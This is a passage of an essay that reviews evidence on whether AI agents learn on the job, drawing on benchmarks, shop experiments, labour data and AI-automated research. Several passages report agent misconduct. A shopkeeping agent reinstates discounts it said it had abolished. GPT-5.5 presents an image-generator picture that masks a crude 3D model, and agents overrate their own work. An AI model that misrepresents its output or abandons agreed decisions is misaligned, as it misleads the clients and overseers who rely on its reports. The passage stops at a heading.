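Employees also have to adapt when their work changes, and remember the old work in case it returns. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, gave agents sequences of 100 to 200 tasks, in which the kind of task changed every 50 tasks. Some changes were small, such as a new database with different conventions. Others moved the agents from simulated science experiments to software tools. Nobody told the agents when a change occurred. Chen and colleagues then tested them on new tasks of every kind in the sequence, so they could not succeed by storing answers.

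They used Gemini 3.6 Flash with three methods. ReasoningBank saves a lesson from each task and retrieves the one from the most similar past task. GEPA, which the Berkeley researchers also tested, rewrites one shared set of instructions. Meta-Harness lets a coding agent edit the instructions, the notes and even the harness's own code. The table shows average changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

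| Method | Overall change by the end | Improvement on each kind of task after practising it | Loss while practising other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | +2.5 | +3.3 | −1.9 |
| GEPA | +3.7 | +6.2 | −4.3 |
| Meta-Harness | +1.4 | +2.2 | −2.1 |

GEPA learned the most but also lost the most, because it added every new rule to instructions that the agent used for everything. When only the database changed, none of the methods helped much. ReasoningBank finished 0.3 points above its starting point, and the other two finished below theirs.

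In one sequence of tasks, an agent became more accurate with practice and then lost most of the gain. In the first 50 tasks, users left out information the agent needed, so it had to ask. It asked in only about 5% of cases before practice and in 29.8% after practice with GEPA, and its accuracy on these tasks rose by 15.5 points. In the next 50 tasks, users supplied everything, and unnecessary questions counted against the agent. GEPA rewrote the instructions to tell it to act without asking. On the earlier kind of task, the agent then asked in only 11.2% of cases, and its accuracy was only 2.5 points higher than before practice.

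The two lessons do not really conflict. An agent that asks when something is missing and otherwise acts would do well in both cases, and most new employees would work this out. GEPA could have written such a rule, and the instructions had room for it, but it misinterpreted the feedback.

Retrieving separate lessons did not solve the problem either, because ReasoningBank retrieves them by similarity and the two kinds of request used almost the same words. By the end, 52% of requests with missing information retrieved a lesson from requests where nothing was missing. In a sequence where the kinds of task had little in common, ReasoningBank never retrieved the wrong kind of lesson for tasks it had already practised, and it forgot nothing. GEPA also forgot nothing in that sequence, because it happened to add new sections to its instructions without changing the old ones. In another sequence,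 it condensed seven sections about databases into one and lost its gains on one of the databases.

### Five assignments in one role

The tasks in these experiments are small. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to the variety of office work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 series of five assignments for 89 roles. In one series, a chip engineer reviews which bug fixes affect the company's product, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, checks their security and finally writes a notice for customers. Later assignments use findings, files and preferences from earlier ones. Agents keep their notes across all 120 series.

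An agent must satisfy every item on a checklist to pass an assignment. If it fails, it is told which broad category was at fault and may revise its work once. A second failure ends the series, and the remaining assignments count as failed. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.67% of all assignments and completed 23.3% of the series. Across 17 systems, the feedback and the chance to revise added a median of 5.3 percentage points.

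These scores alone are weak evidence of whether agents learn from experience. An agent with the same 76% chance of passing each assignment it reached, however much experience it had, would pass about 47% of all assignments and complete every assignment in about 25% of the series, close to the best system's results. Later assignments may be harder, though, and experience could have helped the best system keep up. Comparing it with fresh copies given the files from earlier assignments but not the notes would show whether experience made a difference. Success on the second chance is also weak evidence of learning, because an agent can correct a report without remembering anything for the next one.

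### Why the results differ

These studies can give very different impressions of how well agents learn. Differences in design explain much of this:

| Test | Length | Feedback | How alike the tasks are | Effect of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBR-bench | 10 attempts | What happens in the game | The same game | Up to 5 more objectives out of 21 |
| Continual Learning Bench | 12 to 120 problems | Results and errors from each problem | Different problems with a shared structure | Up to 24% of the possible gain |
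| Bank requests | 4 rounds | Success or failure, or full corrections | The same requests | Success 1.6 to 2.6 times as frequent |
| Changing tasks | 100 to 200 tasks | Success or failure | Several kinds in turn | 1 to 4 points on average |

The bank experiment gives the clearest evidence about feedback because it varied nothing else. Without memory, Mistral Large never solved 84 of the requests. When it was told only whether it had succeeded, it solved 5 of them, and when it was given corrections, it solved 22. An agent that is told only that it failed can rule out one approach but still has to find a better one. However, once the agent with the weaker feedback had solved a request, it solved it again in the next round 88% of the time, compared with 65% for the agent that received corrections. Feedback at work usually falls between the two, as when a podcaster tells his editor that a cut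 feels wrong, which is more informative than "failure" but much less informative than the correct edit.

Similarity between tasks can help an agent learn, but it can also cause forgetting. An agent learns most easily when it meets the same situation again, as at the bank. Tasks that look alike but need different treatment cause the most confusion, as the requests with and without missing information did. People also confuse similar cases, such as two customers with similar names but different payment terms, but they can usually ask a colleague, and they notice when an approach has stopped working. Chen and colleagues gave their agents no way to ask which kind of task they were doing.

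Longer practice did not always help. When Epoch extended its runs from 10 attempts to 18, the extra attempts had so little effect that it dropped them to save money. In the changing sequences, later tasks erased part of the gains from earlier ones. An employee's value depends on lessons adding up over hundreds of days, but the evidence that agents can learn this way is weakest for longer runs.

### What nobody has tested

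None of these experiments follows an agent through months in one real job. Epoch's comparison with people capped play at 60 hours, while six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours. Real work also includes colleagues who change their minds, feedback that arrives weeks late or is wrong, and mistakes that affect what happens next. Most of the tests start each task from a clean state or repeat a situation in a way that would never happen in an office.

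An employer could run a better test by giving the same job to an agent and several new recruits for six months. Each month, a fresh copy of the agent's model and some newly hired people would do a sample of the same work. The fresh copy would have access to the company's ordinary files but not to the agent's notes. The difference in performance between the agent and the fresh copy would show how much the agent had gained from experience. The difference between the original recruits and the newer ones would roughly show the same for people, though some of the weaker original recruits would have left.

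Such a trial would be expensive, and it would suit customer support better than podcast editing because the results are easier to judge. The employer would also have to keep the same model for all six months, to avoid mistaking a better model for a more experienced one. The developer would probably have released a successor by the end, so the employer could also test whether the old model with six months of notes works better than the new one on its first day.

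## How much paid work current models can do

Employers are already deciding what work to give AI, though no one has yet run such a six-month trial. Researchers have tried to measure how much paid work current models can do by having them complete professional tasks, do whole freelance projects and run small shops. These tests differ in how much the model has to find out for itself. The professional tasks come with full instructions and all the necessary files. The freelance projects also come with a written brief, but the model has to deliver a whole project that the client will accept. To run a shop, the model has to learn over weeks what customers buy, which suppliers to trust and which discounts lose money.

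### Professional tasks with the files supplied

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, including compliance officers, real estate brokers, and film and video editors. Americans in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished product for each. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives the example of an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer preparing a quote for a customer, using a spreadsheet of prices and international standards that can be found online.

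Other experts in the same occupation then ranked unlabelled work from the AI and the human professional, taking over an hour for each comparison. On the 220 tasks OpenAI has published, each model made three attempts per task, and three experts graded each attempt. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which the expert judged its work at least as good as the professional's. Graders may sometimes have guessed which work came from AI, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, so any single verdict is fairly unreliable.

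When OpenAI released the test in 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Artificial Analysis (2026) has since run the tasks on newer models, and found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, while Claude Fable 5.1 took 60. But its version of the test compares models only with one another, so it doesn't measure how often they match a professional.

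A score of 74% does not mean AI can do 74% of these people's work. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge, private data, a company's own software or communication with other people. They also put everything the worker needed to know into the prompt and attached files. This removes the gap that Patel and Amodei disagree about, because the person who wrote the task had already worked out what the employer wanted and which files mattered. A model could do well at the video editors' tasks without being able to learn anything about Patel's audience.

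In one experiment, researchers cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find figures in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and had particular trouble working out the context. This supports Patel only weakly, because GPT-5 is now an old model and nobody gave the shortened prompts to human experts who were new to the task. The experts might also have done worse, or they might have asked a question, which the test did not allow.

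*APEX-Agents*, a benchmark from the company Mercor, requires more searching. Its tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and the relevant documents are in folders that also contain duplicates and files from unrelated clients. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score in February 2026, at 30%, although an expert needs only about two hours per task. The extra files don't fully explain the low score, because the designers also revised the tasks to make them harder for models.

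### The cost of checking

An employer who uses AI for such tasks has to pay somebody to check the result. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time an expert saves by trying a model once, reviewing its work and redoing the task if the work isn't good enough. The expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

where *M* is the time the model takes, *R* the time an expert takes to review its work, *H* the time an expert takes to do the task and *w* the model's success rate. On average *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and succeeded 39% of the time, so the expected time is

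4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

The expert is therefore only 1.12 times as fast with GPT-5 as without it. GPT-4o, which succeeded 12.5% of the time, would slow the expert down.

If the model succeeded 74% of the time and the times stayed the same, the expert would be 1.85 times as fast. Even if the model always succeeded, the expert would be only about 3.6 times as fast, because reviewing the work took 27% as long as doing it. Review would probably get quicker with practice, as the researchers point out, and companies often review human work too. But someone who knows what the employer wants still has to review the work, so part of the job has moved from producing the work to judging it.

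The calculation also leaves out the damage caused by serious mistakes. When experts looked again at the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3% of the losing deliverables catastrophic, a category that includes insulting a customer and giving a wrong diagnosis. If GPT-5 lost 61% of comparisons, that is nearly 2% of everything it produced. At that rate, a worker who completed ten such tasks a week would produce a catastrophic deliverable every five or six weeks. Nearly half of the losing deliverables were acceptable but not as good as the professional's.

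### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for paying clients. The projects include architectural drawings, product animations, games, music and data analysis. On average, a project took a professional 29 hours and cost about $630, but half cost $200 or less. In one, the client wants an engagement ring redesigned with a differently cut stone, as a 3D model and as realistic images in two colours of gold.

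An agent receives the brief and the client's files and has to deliver the finished project. Three people compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that the majority judges acceptable. This standard is stricter than a checklist, which Mazeika and colleagues tried first. They found that a design could meet every listed requirement and still look unprofessional.

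The best agent at launch in October 2025, a commercial product called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Its successful projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so it tended to succeed on cheaper work. GDPval's best model was close to matching professionals at about the same time, but GDPval's tasks were shorter. Many of the projects Manus attempted also required pictures, sound or 3D models, which language models handle less well than text.

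Freelancers draw on experience, and those who supplied projects had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. But most of what they had learned was their trade, which a model could in principle learn before release by practising on other people's projects. They often knew little about the client beyond the brief.

### Why clients would have rejected the work

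Mazeika and colleagues sorted the reasons evaluators gave in about 400 assessments. The percentages add up to more than 100 because an agent's work could have more than one problem. The reasons describe what was wrong with the work, and the right-hand column is an interpretation of the likely causes.

| Problem | Share of deliverables | Example | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of simple shapes | Mostly missing skill |
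| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video of eight seconds instead of eight minutes | Missing skill, and poor checking |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file | Mostly poor checking |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each view | Missing skill, and poor checking |

Mazeika and colleagues say that many failures came from agents' inability to verify and correct their work, especially when this meant moving around a 3D building or playing a game. An agent could detect an empty file by opening it, or tell that its eight-second video was too short by comparing it with the brief, but it might still be unable to make the longer video.

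Failures caused by not knowing the client do not appear in the table, but the test's design made them unlikely. The freelancers supplied briefs with enough information to complete the work, and Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required teamwork or discussion with the client. The low scores of 2025 are therefore poor evidence for Patel's argument, since the agents failed for reasons that would have made them bad at the job even if they had known the client for years.

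### From 2.5% to 41% in a year

Better models and better tools raised the scores without any learning on the job, as we would expect if skill and checking were the main problems. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026. In the 10 November ranking given by the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of projects to a professional standard, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%.

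Some of the rise came from changes in the test conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a powerful chip for work such as rendering. A second agent, acting as a demanding client, opened the files and criticized the work, and the first agent revised it until the second was satisfied or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety says this helped because agents are too optimistic about their own work, but gives no separate figure for the effect.

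AI remains a poor judge of such projects. The center built an automated judge and adjusted it until its scores for older models matched those of human evaluators. The automated judge then estimated GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, while human evaluators put it at 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was crude. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right software.

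The results also suggest that METR's time horizons, which rely mostly on software tasks, don't apply to freelance work in general. Agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They still couldn't do some work that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, but they did some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

An automation rate of 41.3% would still leave many clients better off hiring a person directly. Suppose an attempt costs $150, the limit the center set for Fable 5, and the client has to hire a freelancer whenever it fails. Trying AI first saves money only if

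150 + 0.587 × price < price

which requires a price above about $363. Half the projects cost $200 or less. This assumes that every attempt uses the full budget, that checking is free and that success does not depend on price, so the true threshold may be quite different. It would also fall quickly if attempts became cheaper.

According to Welingelichte Kringen, the Center for AI Safety says that the best score has been doubling every three months and that AI may soon be able to do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The doubling time matches the figures from October 2025 to November 2026. But a score of 41.3% can double only once more, and even a perfect score would cover only work that comes with a complete brief. Projects with many files that must be consistent with each other, such as building plans, are still among the hardest.

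In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks that Epoch AI needed done. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2, which could satisfy clients on 41.3% of the freelance projects. Patel would expect this pattern if regular employees need knowledge that freelancers do not. However, the trial reflects the judgement of one demanding employer, and research work may also require skills that the freelance projects don't.

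### Running a shop for weeks

Running a shop gives an agent more to learn, because it keeps seeing the results of its own decisions. In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. As Anthropic describes in *Project Vend* (2025), the agent chose the stock, set prices, answered customers on Slack and asked people from Andon Labs to fill the shelves. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window.

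The agent was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests but bad at making money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. Customers often talked it into discounts. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

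A human shopkeeper who did this would seem unable to learn, yet the lesson about discounts would fit in a one-line note, and the agent had the means to write one. But it did not reliably record such decisions, look them up and stick to them when the next customer asked for a discount. More room for memory would not have fixed this, though training might.

Simulations give similar evidence. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, tested whether models could run a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each step is easy, but a run can use more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs in which it misread a delivery date or forgot an order, after which its performance deteriorated and rarely recovered. These breakdowns weren't clearly connected with when the context window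 filled up, so Backlund and Petersson doubt that memory limits caused them.

For the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic moved to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and gave the agent better tools, including an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. It also made the agent follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before promising a customer a product. The shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks. A second agent, which Anthropic appointed as chief executive to impose discipline, was less useful because it approved most requests for lenient treatment.

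Newer models did better in simulation too. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 in the second version of Vending-Bench, which simulates a year and starts the agent with $500. Andon Labs estimated that a good player could make about $63,000. Developers can evidently produce a better shopkeeper by training a new model, even if each model stays fixed after training. In the real shop, though, people at Anthropic and Andon Labs had studied the first month's mistakes and designed the procedures that prevented them, much as Sumner corrected the agents that translated Bun. A small shop's owner who bought such an agent would hope not to have to do that work.

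### Adoption, revenue and jobs

Many more companies use AI than a year ago, but there is less evidence that it has affected their profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of respondents reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. Nick Bloom, an economist at Stanford, says in a 2026 Upwork press release that most of the nearly 6,000 executives he and his colleagues surveyed had seen little measurable impact.

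In the US Census Bureau's survey, which covers a wider range of firms, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). At that pace, about half a percentage point a month, half of American firms would use AI by about 2031. This is a poor forecast, because new technologies often spread faster after a slow start. The share also doesn't measure how much work AI does, since a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot can count as a user in the same way as a firm that has AI do its accounts.

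AI companies' revenue has grown far faster. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue went from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9 or 10 billion in 2025. He expected the tenfold annual growth to slow somewhat in 2026, but it seems to have sped up. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) that annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

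Together that would be about $135 billion a year, or 0.27% of the $50 trillion Patel gives for the world's wages. Revenue is an imperfect measure of how much human work AI has replaced. If AI does a job for a tenth of the wage, $135 billion could represent $1.35 trillion of work. But much of the revenue comes from uses that replace nobody. Still, the figures make Patel's forecast of hundreds of billions by 2030 look cautious, and a few more years of fast growth would reach Amodei's trillions.

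Employment has changed mainly for the young. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This fits Patel's argument well, since a model that never learns on the job can most easily replace the workers who have had the least time to do so. But a company that wants fewer staff for any reason will usually stop hiring before it dismisses anyone, which also hurts the young most.

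AI should affect freelance work sooner than permanent jobs, because a client can choose not to post the next project. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, studied 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. There, a freelancer's education, job history and ratings also became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who would be hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. Clients seem to have become more willing to hire cheaper freelancers, perhaps because AI had made freelancers' work more alike.

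Some freelance work has grown. Upwork reports that new contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13%. If both figures cover the same contracts, total earnings rose by about 65%. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI and Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies profit from demand for AI-related work, so they have reason to emphasize this growth. Siddiq and Zhang's data end before most of the rise in the Remote Labor Index. If clients respond to the newer agents, the effect would appear in contracts from late 2026 onwards.

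### Slow companies or incomplete workers?

Amodei argues that even a very capable model takes time to spread. His best evidence is Claude Code, which a developer can start using at once. Start-ups nonetheless adopt such products many months before a large food company does, even though both get the same model. At the large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve the product, and managers have to explain the purchase to their staff and plan how to give thousands of developers access. Old software may also need changes before an agent can work with it. Even so, Amodei says large companies are adopting Claude Code much faster than they usually adopt new technology.

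Patel calls this explanation "cope". He argues that an AI should be easier to take on than a person, because it can read a company's messages and documents in minutes and copies can share what they know. Hiring a person is also risky, because the applicants may be the ones other employers didn't want, whereas a company can test one copy of a model and then employ as many as it likes. Companies hire people anyway because people are useful, so Patel concludes that if companies hesitate over AI, it must be because AI is less useful.

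The comparison with hiring is less decisive than it sounds, because companies already have contracts, managers, insurance and computer accounts designed for human employees. An AI worker requires new arrangements, and nobody has settled who is responsible when it makes a mistake. These obstacles would exist even if the AI were as good as an experienced employee. But a company would largely need to make these changes only once, and if AI could save it most of its wage bill, even a slow company would have a strong reason to make them.

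Amodei plans Anthropic's spending around the delay. He told Patel that if the company bought $1 trillion a year of computing power for the end of 2027 and its revenue was only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. He therefore buys less computing power than his hopes for the technology would justify. This shows that he is sincerely unsure how quickly revenue will follow, but the same caution would be sensible if the models turned out to lack something important.

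Patel and Amodei also disagree less than Patel's word suggests. Amodei said that he did not believe current models were basically artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can), and that everyone in Washington would know if a country of geniuses existed. Patel accepted that adoption could cause a slight delay. So both think that today's models are incomplete and that companies are slow to adopt them, but they disagree about how much each factor explains the gap between test scores and employment.

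### Data that could separate the explanations

National adoption figures can't show which explanation is right, because they would rise gradually under either one. A study that followed the same companies over time, recording when each one approved an agent, which model it used and which jobs it stopped filling, would be more informative.

| Comparison | If companies are slow | If models cannot learn the job |
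|---|---|---|
| One company, same model, for two years after approval | AI takes over more and more whole jobs | AI takes over some tasks and then stops |
| New companies and old ones | New companies need far fewer employees from the start | New companies also keep hiring for jobs that take months to learn |
| Well-documented and poorly documented jobs in one company | AI spreads through both once the company has approved it | AI spreads mainly through the well-documented jobs |
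| A new feature that lets the same model learn on the job | Little immediate change | A sudden rise in replacement, even at companies that had stalled |

The first comparison is hard to make because companies would have to keep using an old model after its developer had released better ones, as they would in a six-month trial of one agent.

McKinsey could survey the same companies again. If those that were scaling agents in 2025 begin to report higher profits in 2026 and 2027, the 37% figure may have stayed flat because so many companies have only just started. If they report no more benefit than newcomers do, extra time alone has not been enough to improve their results.

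Researchers could use hiring records to test whether knowledge of a particular employer protects workers from being replaced by AI. An experienced accountant who moves to a new company has years of general skill but at first knows no more about that company than a graduate does. If AI mostly lacks knowledge of the employer, companies should hire fewer experienced outsiders as well as fewer graduates, while keeping the accountants they have. If AI mostly lacks the skill that accountants build over a career, companies should still want experienced outsiders. Companies that are slow to dismiss people would also hire fewer outsiders, so researchers would have to look separately at companies that are growing and don't need to cut staff.

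## AI research: could models with fixed weights invent what they lack?

AI developers are among the employers now giving work to AI. If models with fixed weights can do most of these companies' research, they might discover how to build a model that learns on the job, even though they cannot learn that way themselves. This is the indirect route to continual learning. On the direct route, human researchers solve the problem with AI as one of their tools.

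### Two dates, four years apart

In June 2025 Patel put even odds on human-like learning on the job by 2032. In a reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave even odds for the end of 2028 and called this difference in timing their only serious disagreement. He expected superhuman AI programmers by about early 2028. They would speed up AI research, and automating the rest of the research would speed it up further, so an advance that seemed likely to take until 2032 would arrive before the end of 2028.

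Kokotajlo expects the change to be gradual. In *AI 2027*, developers add a round of training every week and eventually every day, increasingly on data from the model's own work. Better methods replace this makeshift one within months.

His date requires a large speed-up. In January 2028, a discovery due in mid-2032 at the ordinary pace is 4.5 years away, so research would have to go 4.5 times as fast to reach it in one year. If research went twice as fast, the discovery would come in spring 2030. A reader who defended the same scenario in reply to Patel's December 2025 essay imagined 5 to 15 years of research being done in 1 to 3 years, a fivefold speed-up.

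Greenblatt's median date for radical change was close to Patel's, around 2032, but he expects AI to automate AI research before it matches the best people's sample efficiency. He estimates that a human lifetime of thought takes about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, while the largest training runs would soon use 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many. A model that learned as much from each experience as a top human, using the same computation, would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once. Greenblatt concludes that AI must either learn less from each experience than people do or use more computation on it. He still expects developers' larger supply of data and environments to be enough to automate research.

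### Must the inventor be a good learner?

In December 2025, Patel doubted that AI that learns so poorly could invent a better learner, a problem people had struggled with for most of a century. He compared the plan to the old joke about losing money on every sale but making it up in volume.

An inventor doesn't usually need the ability that the invention provides. The programmers of the first chess computers to beat grandmasters could not have beaten those grandmasters themselves. Patel's objection is more convincing as a claim about research, which people may themselves have to learn by doing. Byrnes's argument about fixed weights supports that version of the objection, since he doubts that a model can spend years developing a new field in its context window.

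The reader who replied to Patel gave the simpler answer that AI only has to speed up ordinary research. It could write all the code, analyse the results and suggest ablations (experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes), while people supplied whatever ideas it could not. On this view, people would do the learning on the job, as the engineers at the company that doubled its pull requests may have done. Patel has since changed his mind, but the argument still depends on how much of the research AI can speed up.

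### What the developers report

Anthropic now publishes an index of how much of its research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without a person. At level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

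Anthropic used its own models to produce these ratings. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. The raters may have overestimated Claude's contribution, and written records may miss decisions that researchers made in conversation. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor key measures.

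Leading 26% of the work does not make research 26% faster. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude saves 80% of the human hours where it leads and 40% where it collaborates, on 64% of the work, and saves nothing on the remaining 10%. Staff then need

0.26 × 0.2 + 0.64 × 0.6 + 0.10 = 54%

of the hours they needed before, and can do about 1.9 times as much. Anthropic's own estimate of its research speed is also below a doubling. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but did not yet believe it was going twice as fast.

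Such estimates are uncertain, partly because people judge their own speed badly. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR warned that staff surveys rarely give well-calibrated answers. It also criticized Anthropic for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI automates all of it. Kokotajlo likewise forecasts that research will speed up before full automation.

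In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure excludes failed tasks. If 70% of tasks succeeded, for example, agents would have completed fewer than 35% without help. An intervention may be only a short hint, though, so the researchers could still have saved most of their time.

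OpenAI's research staff run agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people give to agents and is weak evidence of how many researchers the agents could replace. A day spent on a hopeless experiment counts as much as a day on a good one. High-level planning is a minimal share of the agents' output, though that may understate its importance because a decision to abandon a project can take one sentence. OpenAI says people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

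The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision, which would be a much larger change than adding more interns.

### Six days on an unpublished question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can already do this kind of work. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The answers weren't online, so the agents could not look them up.

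Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission. They gave one of Claude's papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who gave a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and resembled the original authors' early approaches.

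The two agents failed mainly in deciding what to do with disappointing results. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers repeatedly criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. Neither started again, although both finished with more than half of their budget for model use left. They also forgot instructions they had acknowledged, such as the page limit.

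Only some of these failures involve memory. An agent that loses track of the page limit needs to take better notes or use them better. But an agent that reads a damning review and still doesn't change its approach already has the information it needs in its context window. Human researchers may have learned when to start again from years of failed projects, but a developer might be able to train that judgment into a model before release.

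Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software. The new agent used a real dataset, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial changes, but it otherwise failed in similar ways. It spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, leaving little money to test its best idea properly.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. The core team, which includes Narayanan, acknowledges that some of its members had already argued publicly that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had restricted its use for AI research. Developers have since released better models, so these results describe mid-2026 and could soon be out of date.

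### Quick checks or years of judgment?

Much of AI research resembles software engineering. Researchers write code, keep logs of their experiments and publish their results. They can often score an idea automatically, for example by measuring how quickly a network reaches a given accuracy. Agents do well at this kind of work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but that models still fail at most complex debugging problems.

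Choosing what to optimize is more like the video editor's job. A researcher has to judge whether a question matters, whether a failed experiment disproved the idea or just tested it poorly, and when a result will convince others. Kirgis and colleagues found the agents weakest at these judgments. Cunningham and colleagues cite more encouraging evidence from Anthropic, a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. Both findings can be true, because an agent can make good individual decisions without noticing that the whole project needs a new direction.

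A researcher's judgment should still be easier to train than the editor's, because judgment about experiments is useful across the field, whereas Patel's taste matters to one podcast. An AI developer also has records of thousands of its own experiments, including unpublished failures, and it owns the weights. It can train its next model on those records without the privacy and cost problems the wholesaler would face. Even if each model's weights stay fixed, the company's models could gain research experience from one version to the next.

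A reliable reward is hard to find. Conference acceptance is slow and noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. AI reviewers are faster, and they criticized many of the same faults in the agents' papers as the human experts did, so a good AI reviewer could provide rewards for reinforcement learning. But both of the agents' papers were bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether the AI reviewers can recognize a good paper or would reject everything.

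### Does faster research keep getting faster?

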